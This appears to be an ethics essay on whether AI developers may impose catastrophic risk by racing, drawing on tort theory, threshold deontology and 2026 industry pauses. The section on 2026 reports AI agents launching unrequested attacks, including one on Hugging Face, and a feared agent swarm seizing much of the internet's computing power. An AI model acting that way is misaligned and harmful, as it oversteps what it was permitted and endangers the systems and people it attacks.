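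Sometimes the act is still to come, but she will have no acceptable alternative to it. Suppose a full tank will eventually explode and destroy the town, so the operator has to drain it on either Monday or Friday. If she drains it on Monday, the gas will kill one person. If she waits until Friday, the wind will have changed and the gas will kill five. Surely she should drain it on Monday. She is like the driver of Foot's trolley, who will kill someone whatever he does, and it would be strange if she had to kill more people because their deaths came later in the week. But Johnson's view seems to tell her to wait, since she would kill no one on Monday if she left the tank alone that day. Johnson could perhaps say that the operator has only one task and that the constraint covers how she carries it out, but then the constraint is no longer relative to the moment of acting.

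If every death becomes a 1 in 100 risk of death, the answers stay much the same. Let T be the weight the operator should give to a risk she imposes now, if an equal risk she imposes later has weight 1. She must not drain the tank on Monday if

T × 0.01 > 5 × 0.01

which means that T is more than 5. Mere agent-relativity sets T at 1. K doesn't appear, because all the risks are hers, and the probability cancels as it did when she was comparing her own risk with her colleagues'. So a time-relative constraint on killing would extend to risk on the multiplicative model, along with its odd verdict about the tank.

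Risk makes more difference when the same bystander is in danger on both days. Suppose his chance of death is 1 in 100 if the operator acts on Monday and 5 in 100 if she waits until Friday. If she has to drain the tank on one of those days, acting on Monday makes him safer, and he would ask her to do it. But if Friday's risk comes from batches she could cancel, he can object that she could spare him both risks. He couldn't make this objection when the larger risk came from a rival, because whether the rival stopped wasn't up to the operator. An agent can therefore justify imposing a risk on someone by pointing to a larger risk to the same person only if she had no harmless way to avoid the larger one.

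### Racing now to slow down later

The case for racing now starts from the claim that a delay would reduce risk more if it came later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a developer should save its caution for the period when caution achieves most, and being ahead would let it be more cautious then.

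Amodei doesn't endorse the whole argument. In November 2026, he denied that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Suppose that racing now carries a 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. At a later, more dangerous stage, the developer will impose a risk of 10 per cent if it hurries, or 4 per cent if it has a lead and uses it to slow down. If it races now and slows down later, the total risk from its systems is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or about 5.9 per cent. If it holds back now and has to hurry later, the risk is 10 per cent. Almost everybody is safer if it races, and the people at risk now are mostly the same people who would be at risk later, so this case looks like that of the operator who drains the tank on Monday.

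But nothing forces the developer to hurry later. It could hold back now and also refuse to enter the dangerous stage without enough time to do so safely, and then its own systems would impose neither risk. It can avoid the 10 per cent risk, just as the operator could cancel the batches. The developer may answer that if it refuses, a rival will go ahead. That may be true, but the larger risk is then the rival's, and the developer has to show that its own racing would reduce that risk, not just promise to be careful later.

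A better reply is that a company is made up of many people, and its present managers can't fully control what their successors, investors and staff will do under pressure. For them, the later risk may be more like a reaction that is already running. But they can't fully control whether the company slows down later, either. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, since a company may find it easier to slow down when it is ahead than to stop when it is behind. Still, the plan makes sense only if the company would resist pressure when ahead despite giving in to it when behind.

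In the example, if the developer would certainly hurry without a lead, racing reduces the total risk as long as the developer is more than about 31 per cent likely to slow down once it has one. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it would stay out of the dangerous stage without a lead, the chance of its slowing down with one has to be more than about 82 per cent. So the more likely the developer is to stay out without a lead, the weaker its excuse for racing now. These figures assume that racing doesn't bring the dangerous stage closer, although Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

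### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

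Amodei's September essay came between these pauses. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training. He also said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

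Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto also mentions that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and that others thought pacing was far too weak.

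By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei then proposed legislation with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thought halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Critics doubt that such statements will hold. One reports that two early investors left talks with Anthropic's leaders believing that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did advance it. Some employees have replied that the company never explicitly committed to holding back, and had only generally tried to do so at one time. The critic also notes that in 2023 Anthropic committed to acting as if making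 AI safe might be extremely hard, unless it had enough evidence to the contrary, and complains that it never explained how it would decide to stop. Anthropic later withdrew its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, which adds to these doubts.

There is also evidence in Anthropic's favor. After training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it right away. Amodei concedes the company has made many mistakes, but says it has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

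The pauses of 2026 are better evidence that these companies can stop than that they will slow down for long. Each summer pause lasted weeks and followed trouble with the companies' own systems, whereas the plan to race first may require months of restraint while a rival catches up and nothing has visibly gone wrong. A company that can stop training for several weeks without an agreement with its rivals will also find it harder to claim that its later risks are beyond its control.

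Anthropic may have had good reasons each time it weakened a commitment, but a plan to slow down later is only as reliable as the company's resistance to good-sounding reasons for putting it off. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of most competitors, yet Amodei still wanted the slowdown to depend on coordination. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* takes the point of his plan to be that the pace of development shouldn't depend on each company's own restraint. That is sensible, but it undermines the argument for racing, which assumed that a leader could slow down because it was ahead.

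Embedded evaluators would make a broken promise easier to detect. As Amodei describes their role, they check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess its models, but they can't order it to stop. A developer that seriously meant to race now and slow down later could give an outside body the power to stop it before it began racing, much as the operator could hand over her keys.

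## Does it matter that the public bears the risk without imposing any in return?

Two companies that race to build dangerous AI endanger each other's staff, since either company could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. But most of the people at risk work for neither company and do nothing that puts a developer in comparable danger. If a developer justifies itself by pointing to a reckless rival, these people can reply that they are not the rival.

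### Pilots, drivers and people on the ground

This reply relies on an idea from tort law, which settles when someone must pay for harming another. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that injured people have a right to compensation if their injuries result from a nonreciprocal risk, one "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks they impose in return. Two planes flying near each other create about the same risk of a collision, so if they collide during normal flight, neither pilot owes the other anything. But if a plane crashes into a house, the homeowner has a right to compensation even if the pilot made no mistake, because houses don't endanger planes. Motorists driving normally also impose about the same risk on each other, while a negligent motorist imposes more risk on other motorists than they impose on him. Fletcher thought motoring as a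 whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians.

Whether a risk is nonreciprocal depends on what the neighbours do. In one English case, water from a man's new reservoir flooded a nearby coal mine, and the courts made him pay. Fletcher thought the courts would have decided differently in textile country, where many landowners had their own dams and reservoirs.

These verdicts rest on the principle that everyone has a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else". The rival view, which Fletcher thought dominant in American courts, is that people may impose a risk without paying for the injuries if the risk's benefits to society exceed its costs, so the homeowner gets no compensation if the benefits of air travel outweigh the costs of occasional crashes.

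However, the homeowner can't use Fletcher's principle to have the flights banned. Fletcher accepted that society may need to distribute risk unequally, and he treated compensation as a substitute for the equal security that some people then lose. If AI killed everyone, compensation would be impossible because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

Compensation could work only if it came in advance. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's reasoning requires this. If the wrong lies in taking more than one's share of security, people should pay for the nonreciprocal risks they impose, whether or not anyone is harmed. She meant this as an objection, because tort law makes people pay only for harm. Paying in advance for the risk of extinction would also be unaffordable. At £2 million for each death, the 6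 per cent risk that comes through company D's system would cost £120,000 per person, or £960 trillion for eight billion people, many times what the world produces in a year. Unlike an airline, then, a developer can't pay for the risk it imposes, so the public's claim to the security itself has to count for more.

Fletcher also allowed excuses. In one case, a gunman threatened a cab driver, who jumped from his moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians. The court excused him, although he had put them in danger. The driver had to react at once to an unexpected threat to his life. A developer may feel just as threatened by its rival, but it chooses to enter the race and plans its systems months or years ahead. And excusing someone only means that we can't fairly hold her responsible. It doesn't give her a right to do the same thing again, or take away the rights of the people she endangered. Nobody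 can sensibly plan to be excused, so a developer deciding whether to build its next system needs a justification.

### A fair exchange

Fletcher compares the risks that people impose on each other. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also considers what they gain. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and looks for a rule for when other considerations override it.

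The simplest rule would permit a risk whenever its benefits outweigh it, but that would let people endanger one person for another's gain. If the benefits had to go to the person at risk, almost nobody could drive, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from most of the strangers who drive there. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. Others may endanger a person by driving if she may do the same to them and the arrangement as a whole benefits her. She can also exchange different kinds of risk. One factory may pollute her air to make something she never buys, while another pollutes someone else's air to make something she does buy.

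An exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while an upper class lives in safety. He rules this out by requiring that any risk a person faces be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Considering what each person gets from the whole arrangement seems better than directly comparing the risks people impose on each other. A blind man who never drives imposes no traffic risk on anyone, but he may depend on buses and ambulances, and it would be odd if every careful driver wronged him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) suggests that a fair system can be required to make up for inequalities that result from disease and disability. So it can be fair to impose a risk on someone who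 imposes none in return, but whoever does so has to show what that person gets from the arrangement.

### How much does reciprocity explain?

Fletcher saw that it is hard to compare unlike risks. If one man keeps a dog and his neighbour keeps a cat, the risks probably offset each other, but this is less clear if one plays ball games in the street and the other goes shooting in nearby woods. Hurd thinks this difficulty is fatal. An ocelot that pounces from a tree and a safe hanging over the pavement are both "risks from above", and she sees no principled way to decide whether that makes them the same kind of risk. We would also have to count all the risks each neighbour imposes. The owner of a pit bull might not impose the greater risk overall if his neighbour, who keeps only goldfish, also has a tractor that could roll and a pond that could flood.

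We can avoid sorting risks into kinds by comparing how likely each person is to kill or injure the other. Hurd would object that such probabilities depend on someone's evidence, and that it is unclear whose to use. This may be a serious problem for neighbours with pets, but it hardly matters here. Even if we add up everything a schoolteacher does that might kill a member of D's staff, including driving and keeping a dog, no reasonable estimate of the total risk will come near 6 per cent.

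It is harder to explain why mutual endangerment should excuse anything. Hurd points out that so many people speed on Californian freeways that the risks are roughly reciprocal, although the benefits don't justify them. Or suppose two plant operators release gas at each other for fun, each giving the other a 1 in 100 chance of death. They are equally at risk, but that doesn't make their conduct reasonable. Fletcher answers that people who take up a risky activity waive some of their own security. That may be true of the two operators, but then the excuse depends on their choice to take part and not on the equality of the risks. His answer is less convincing for a nurse who drives because there is no bus.

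Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to base compensation on nonreciprocity. He argues that it is overridden by how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. This seems right. Reciprocity matters mostly because people who impose similar risks on each other have usually chosen the activity and gain something from it. Where they haven't, as with the speeding drivers, reciprocity does little to excuse imposing the risk.

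Accepting Slavny's criticism doesn't help the AI developer much, because D could avoid imposing its risk by not building, while the schoolteacher can't avoid a danger to the whole world by moving house. Only the benefits might count in D's favour.

### What a rival's recklessness excuses

Suppose two pilots race each other low over a town. If they collide, neither can complain that the other was racing. But neither can use the other's recklessness as an excuse to the people in the houses below, who aren't in the race. Likewise, if R's managers complain about the 6 per cent risk from D's system, D can answer that R's system imposes a 12 per cent risk on D's own staff. D can't give the schoolteacher that answer. She also has a complaint against R, but that doesn't reduce her complaint against D, just as a debt isn't smaller because someone else also owes the lender money.

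This fits an agent-relative constraint better than a rule to minimise total risk. If only the total mattered, it would make no difference whether the people bearing a risk were also imposing one. But what D owes the schoolteacher depends on what D does to her and what she does to D, and R's conduct changes neither.

R's conduct can still matter in another way. If one pilot could make the town safer by forcing the other to land, he could give the residents a reason that concerns them. This same-victim justification doesn't depend on reciprocity. D may therefore justify its system to the schoolteacher by saying that it lowers her own risk, if D has good evidence for this, but not by saying that R is behaving just as badly.

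### Does the public share the benefits, and does it accept the risk?

AI could also bring cures and cheaper goods to people who never work for an AI company, so its benefits are not all private. This matters for compensation too, because according to *The Domain of Torts*, people who seek a purely private benefit are liable for harm from any nonreciprocal risk they impose, however large the benefit.

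Hansson's rule requires that each person gain on balance and receive a fair share, so some public benefit is not enough. The relevant gain is also smaller than it first appears. If slower and safer development would bring most of the same cures a few years later, taking the extra risk of racing only brings them sooner. That matters a great deal to someone dying now, but much less to a healthy child, who also has more years to lose.

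Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, begins by asking who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. A developer's managers do all three. Most members of the public bear the risk and may share the benefits, but have little part in the decision.

Surveys give some idea of what the public would decide. Three American polls from autumn 2026 appeared in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* (The Straits Times) and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026).

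| Poll | Date and sample | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026; US adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 US adults, online | Is it more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | 73% safely and responsibly, 23% ahead |
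| Reuters/Ipsos | Same poll | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults, margin of error 2.5 points | Several questions on harms, benefits and competition | Most would slow AI down, and very few would stop it completely |

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes an earlier YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, commissioned by a think tank in September 2023. In that poll, 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence.

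However, most people in the CBS News poll thought that the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and most thought that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. A developer could fairly cite these answers against the claim that the public wants no AI at all.

But none of these questions measures whether people accept the risk. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because she fears for her job, and few people will say they are against developing something "safely and responsibly". It would be better for pollsters to give a probability of catastrophe, describe the benefits and what rivals are likely to do, and ask respondents whether they would accept that risk for themselves and their families. The pollsters also asked only Americans, while most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

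Even a favourable majority would not amount to everyone's consent. Hansson doesn't require everyone's consent, because if each person had a veto, nobody could drive or heat a house with coal. He requires a fair system, and one sign of fairness is that the people at risk have some say in the rules. As things stand, the polls suggest that most Americans would choose a slower pace than the one the companies have set.

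### Restraint that others don't return

A developer might reply that slowing down is pointless if nobody else does. This reply appeals to reciprocity of restraint (whether others are holding back), not reciprocity of risk (whether the people an agent endangers also endanger the agent). R's refusal to hold back may release D from a promise to R to do the same, but the schoolteacher hasn't broken any such promise.

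Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Deontological Bars?*, looks for a test of when others' conduct releases someone from a moral rule. He begins with the idea that people should follow the rules they would want everyone to follow. This forbids assassinating bad leaders, but it also seems to require Ukraine to disband its army, since the world would be better if every country did. He next considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This would allow Ukraine to keep its army, but it would also allow a blogger to spread misinformation, because so many others already do.

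Alexander settles on a third version: one shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that one would be "playing cooperate while your enemy plays defect". (In game theory, cooperating means keeping to a mutually beneficial arrangement, and defecting means exploiting those who keep to it.) Ukraine qualifies for the exception because its enemy would keep an army even if Ukraine gave up its own. The blogger doesn't qualify, because other people's misinformation isn't aimed at him and he won't automatically lose if he stays honest.

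Alexander then asks whether people may support the least irresponsible AI company. He concludes that this breaks no functioning norm, because AI companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and no other group is holding back because it expects supporters of the more responsible companies to hold back too. But he notes that the same reasoning would let someone become a concentration camp guard if he expected to be 90 per cent as brutal as his average colleague. Alexander thinks that refusing the job would require acting as if everyone would follow the rule, which brings back the problem about Ukraine.

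Alexander's third version can separate the two cases if we apply it strictly. The guard has no enemy who will exploit his restraint. If he turns the job down, a crueller man will take it, but that man will be cruel to the prisoners, not to the guard. The guard is therefore like the blogger, and the exception doesn't cover him. Alexander gets the opposite result because he asks only whether the norm is broken, as in his second version. On the strict reading, his argument for supporting an AI company is also incomplete, because supporters would have to show both that the norm is broken and that refusing leaves them vulnerable to someone who defects against them.

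Reciprocity of risk explains why this difference matters. Ukraine's army mainly endangers soldiers who are attacking Ukraine, whereas the guard would beat people who have done nothing to him. The distinction isn't exact, since armies also kill civilians. But an enemy's aggression doesn't excuse a country for endangering people who take no part in that aggression. If Ukraine fired missiles over a neutral country and some might fall short, it could not justify this to that country's citizens by saying that Russia does the same.

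The guard's one remaining argument is that the prisoners will suffer less if he takes the job. This is a same-victim justification, and an appeal to reciprocity can't refute it. The argument would have some force if the prisoners begged him to take the job. But unlike the plant operator, he would be harming people intentionally. A man who took the job to smuggle in food, and who beat nobody, would have a far better case.

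An AI developer resembles Ukraine in one respect, because a rival may overtake it if it alone holds back. Alexander doubts that every such loss justifies abandoning restraint. He thinks honest bloggers should stay honest even if they lost 10 per cent of their subscribers to dishonest ones, though he can't say how large a loss would change that. A developer could lose much more than 10 per cent of its customers. But it would respond to its rival by building a system that endangers everyone, including people who have never competed with either company, and in that respect it is more like the guard.

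## Can a large enough catastrophe override the constraint?

A developer could admit that a rival's recklessness is no excuse and still argue that no constraint should stop it from reducing the danger when everyone might die. Few people would follow Kant in endorsing the saying "do justice though the world perish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many would reject any theory that forbade torturing one innocent person if that were the only way to save a million people from a hidden nuclear device.

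Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is a popular response. On this view, a constraint holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, but gives way when the harm averted exceeds a certain amount, called the catastrophe threshold. Michael Moore, who declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture, compares a constraint to a dam, behind which water can rise without doing any damage until it spills over the top. Moore sets the threshold very high and doubts that a real interrogator would ever face consequences bad enough to reach it. Nagel suggested fifty lives as an example of the threshold for deliberately killing an innocent person.

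Shelly Kagan calls people who hold such views deontologists. Saul Smilansky objects that they are pluralists, who care about both constraints and consequences and sometimes let one override the other. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, sides with Kagan because constraints still settle nearly every ordinary choice. He adds that breaking a constraint remains wrong in one respect even when it is the right thing to do, so the agent may owe the victim an apology or other amends.

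### Why there and not somewhere else?

In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Larry Alexander criticised Moore's position, partly on the grounds that any catastrophe threshold is arbitrary. If a thousand lives are enough to justify torture, why not nine hundred? Anthony Ellis had raised a similar problem using a case in which terrorists have hijacked a plane and will kill the 400 people on board unless someone murders an innocent person. If murder is wrong to save one passenger and right to save 400, it must become right at some number in between. Ellis thought nobody could say which number, because the wrongness of murder and the value of its results have no common scale.

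Cook replaces the single threshold with a range. For example, murder might be forbidden if it would save fewer than 50 people, optional if it would save 50 to 100, and obligatory if it would save more. He would find the ends of the range by averaging people's considered judgements. Alexander had said that even if almost everyone's intuitions settled on 56 lives, he would want to know why that number mattered. Cook answers that moderate deontology only tries to give structure to common sense, so it doesn't need a deeper explanation.

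A range fits the uncertainty many people feel about such cases, but it requires justifying two figures instead of one. Averaging is also awkward for a global risk, because Cook would let each culture set its own figures, but an AI developer endangers people in every culture at once, and they may disagree about how much would justify it. Moore's own reply, in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), is more promising. He argues that the most stringent obligation prevails both below and above the threshold, so the theory doesn't need a separate principle for cases where consequences override the constraint. However, as he recognises, this requires an account of stringency that doesn't assume the verdicts it is supposed to explain.

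### Odd results near the line

Alexander also described three cases in which a catastrophe threshold seems to give strange results. In each, it is permissible to torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

In the first case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs in several places. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 people are now in danger, so it seems that the police must stop, even though they will have tortured someone to save only one person. Cook replies that they should continue, because saving all 100 justifies the torture from start to finish. But he adds that if the terrorist was only going to reveal where 50 of the hostages were, the torture was never permissible. The police can't know this when they begin, so they need a rule about probabilities.

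In the second case, there are only 99 hostages. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb so that his life is at stake too, then torture the mother and save everybody. The man was already near enough to risk injury, so he may end up better off. Cook answers that the police commit a further wrong by using him as a means to torture, and that 100 lives are enough to justify only the torture. He accepts that a million lives would justify both wrongs. This seems right, and it also counts against a company that speeds up its rivals and then cites the greater danger as its reason for building.

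In the third case, the police have the terrorist's innocent brother and sister, and torture both because they aren't sure torturing one will be enough. Saving 100 lives can justify torturing one person but not two, so Alexander asks whose rights the police have violated. Cook says the wrong is impersonal and isn't done to either sibling. That avoids the puzzle, but anyone who bases constraints on the standing of particular people will find it hard to accept. It seems better to say that the police wronged both siblings by acting on a plan that saving 100 lives couldn't justify.

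### Taking the others into account

More broadly, Alexander objects that threshold deontologists treat people as expendable once enough others are in danger. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, replies by comparing two people. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, can save 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik can stop a bomb from killing 10,001 people only by killing a bystander with the detonator inside his body. Each would save a net 10,000 lives. We would admire Claudia for acting eagerly and with pride, but we would worry about Janik's character if he did the same. Johnson thinks Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", Stephen de Wijze's term for the anguish of someone who has had to do something terrible. The constraint still applies to Janik, because he owes the bystander this response even though killing him is right.

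Johnson also tries to derive the catastrophe threshold from respect for persons, the usual basis for constraints. She argues that respect includes acknowledging everyone an act affects. If no number of deaths could change Janik's decision, he isn't really taking the 10,001 into account. An absolutist could answer that they do affect his decision whenever he can save them without killing anybody. But it would still be strange if their lives counted for so much in that choice and could never change his decision in this one.

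This argument supports having some catastrophe threshold but doesn't determine where it lies. Johnson leaves that to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Her view also implies that even a developer with a sufficient justification for endangering the public ought to do so reluctantly, and that excitement about the launch would be a bad sign.

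### A number or a ratio?

Nagel's threshold of fifty lives could be a fixed number or, as Cook applies it, a ratio of fifty people saved for each person killed. The two readings give the same threshold only when an agent is certain to kill exactly one person.

| Choice | At least 50 lives saved | At least 50 saved for each one killed |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 person to save 50 | Permitted | Permitted |
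| Kill 40 people to save 50 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Take a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1 person to save 1 from certain death | Forbidden | Permitted |

The second row assumes that once the catastrophe threshold is met, only the total number of deaths matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear how threshold deontologists should reason beyond that point. But a view that permits killing 40 people to save 50, and forbids killing one to save 49, gives little weight to killing. Ordinary judgement also seems to favour a ratio, since people in experiments that varied the numbers responded to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, not to the difference between them.

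A fixed threshold also gives an awkward result for risk. If the catastrophe threshold is 50 lives, Ana may kill one person to stop 50 killings. The operator at the industrial plant would have to protect 5,000 people from a 1 in 100 risk of death before she could expect to save 50 lives, even though she would impose only a 1 in 100 risk on the bystander. So it would take a hundred times as many people to justify endangering the bystander as killing him.

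Threshold deontologists can avoid this result by using a sliding scale, on which the catastrophe threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. For instance, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. If a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone is a hundredth as serious as killing him, the operator needs to avert only half an expected death, which she does by protecting 50 people from a 1 in 100 risk. Applied to risk in this way, the sliding scale becomes a ratio of 50 to 1, which is the multiplicative model with K set at 50. Critics see this as a collapse into a kind of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does herself, but that extra weight keeps the constraint agent-relative.

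### Does the catastrophe have to be likely?

Threshold deontologists usually discuss disasters that will certainly happen unless someone acts. Nagel, as Cook quotes him, thought it right to keep to absolute restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them were "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". An AI developer can't claim such certainty, so it would have to rely on expected deaths.

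Counting only expected deaths can justify too much. Suppose the threshold for killing is 1,000 lives, and a scientist believes that murdering a colleague has a one in a million chance of preventing an accident that would kill a billion people. The murder averts 1,000 expected deaths, so by this count he may commit it, although he will almost certainly have killed her for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can dominate moral decisions.

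Requiring the catastrophe to be likely would prevent this, but it has the same faults as a risk threshold. If the chance had to be above 50 per cent, a 49 per cent chance of saving a billion people could never justify killing one person, while a 51 per cent chance of saving 2,000 could.

A better test is how good the evidence is. If astronomers had tracked an asteroid for years and knew that it had a 1 in 100 chance of killing a billion people, that would justify more than somebody's guess that a new technology had a 1 in 5 chance of doing so. Good evidence doesn't remove the whole difficulty, because the scientist's murder seems wrong even if his estimate is exact. It is disturbing because he causes a certain death for a minute chance of a rescue. The problem is less severe when the agent imposes only a risk, as the operator and the developer do.

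### Catastrophe on both sides

Company D's system has a causal share of 6 percentage points, and building it lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 20 to 18 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, D imposes 480 million expected deaths and reduces total expected deaths by 160 million. That reduction meets any fixed catastrophe threshold up to 160 million lives. But D imposes three expected deaths for each one it averts, so it fails any test that requires it to avert more than it imposes.

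However, this comparison is unfair to D, because the 160 million is what remains after subtracting the deaths that D imposes. D's entry lowers the risk from company R by 8 percentage points, or 640 million expected deaths. In Johnson's example, it hardly matters whether we say that Janik saves 10,001 people or a net 10,000, but for D the total is four times the net figure. When we say that Ana could kill one person to save five, we count all five, so the matching ratio for D is 640 to 480, or about 1.33 to 1. This is much less than the 5 to 1 at which most deontologists think Ana must still refuse.

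So D may build if the catastrophe threshold is a fixed number, but not if it is a ratio of the kind deontologists have in mind. Neither version suits a case in which the act protects the same people it puts at risk.

With a fixed threshold, the answer depends on how many people there are, not on how much safer each of them becomes. If D lowered everyone's risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would avert a net 80,000 expected deaths, far more than a catastrophe threshold of 1,000. But the operator who replaces a 5 per cent risk to one bystander with a 1 per cent risk averts a net 0.04 expected deaths, and could never meet that threshold.

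A threshold set as a ratio can be far too strict. Suppose R's system were certain to kill everyone, and D could prevent that by building a system with a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk prevented would be about 17 times the risk imposed. If the constraint could be overridden only at 50 to 1, D would have to let everyone die, even though they would all want it to build the system.

A catastrophe threshold is the point at which protecting some people justifies infringing the rights of others. If D makes everyone safer, it sacrifices no one's safety for anyone else's, so it doesn't need a catastrophe to justify what it does. It needs one only to justify the risk to people it leaves worse off. Suppose R's system threatens only the northern half of the world's population and D's threatens only the southern half. D's entry averts 320 million expected deaths in the north and imposes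 240 million in the south. Here it seems right to require a certain ratio of deaths averted to deaths imposed, and D falls far short of it.

But D might make nearly everyone safer. Suppose one person in a thousand would have died of other causes before R finished its system, and so faces D's 6 per cent risk without gaining anything. D then imposes 480,000 expected deaths on these eight million people and averts a net 160 million among the rest. It averts more than 300 expected deaths for each one it imposes on people who gain nothing, which is enough even on Nagel's figure. So D may still be permitted to build even if a few people gain nothing, provided that its estimates are right.

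### When every company is the exception

R can make the same argument. If each company building alone would create a 20 per cent risk, and both building together an 18 per cent risk, each can say that by building it averts 160 million expected deaths. If both conclude that a catastrophe of this size overrides the constraint, and build, expected deaths rise from zero to 1.44 billion. On Cook's view, each might have a duty to build, since breaking the constraint becomes obligatory past the top of the range.

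A fixed catastrophe threshold therefore restrains almost nobody when human extinction is possible. A company only has to believe that it makes the world safer by something like a thousandth of a percentage point, which it can't measure. The examples in this debate also leave out self-interest. Janik gains nothing by killing the bystander, whereas a developer that decides it qualifies for the exception may earn billions. That is a reason to have someone else decide whether the exception applies, and to require more than a small estimated benefit.

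### Saunders's margin

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, holds in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". A developer would have to examine the costs and benefits with equal rigour and submit its case to independent reviewers. The benefits would also have to far exceed the costs. Saunders says that 1.1 times the costs isn't enough and that 10 times might be, if the developer is confident that it hasn't made a tenfold error.

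Saunders's model is the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb in 1945. Some scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but calculations before the test gave them overwhelming evidence that it wouldn't. Saunders could imagine accepting the test on that evidence, but he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high, and D's causal share is sixty times that.

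Saunders's reason for a tenfold margin differs from a deontologist's reason for setting K at 10. Saunders wants rules that limit the damage when people are wrong, and he compares his approach to rule consequentialism, which judges rules by what would happen if people in similar situations adopted them. If D knew every probability exactly, this reason for a margin would disappear, but the deontologist's K would remain because it reflects the difference between harming people and failing to protect them.

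One reply is that if D holds back, the risk stays at 20 per cent instead of falling to 18. Saunders fears the harms of action more than those of inaction, and thinks this is right when nobody could recover from a failure. But nobody could recover from a catastrophe caused by R's system either, so the impossibility of recovery doesn't by itself favour inaction. The required margin also can't always be tenfold. Suppose R alone would create a 50 per cent risk and D could replace it with a 6 per cent risk. The benefit is only about eight times the harm, but it would be hard to tell the public that D had to refuse.

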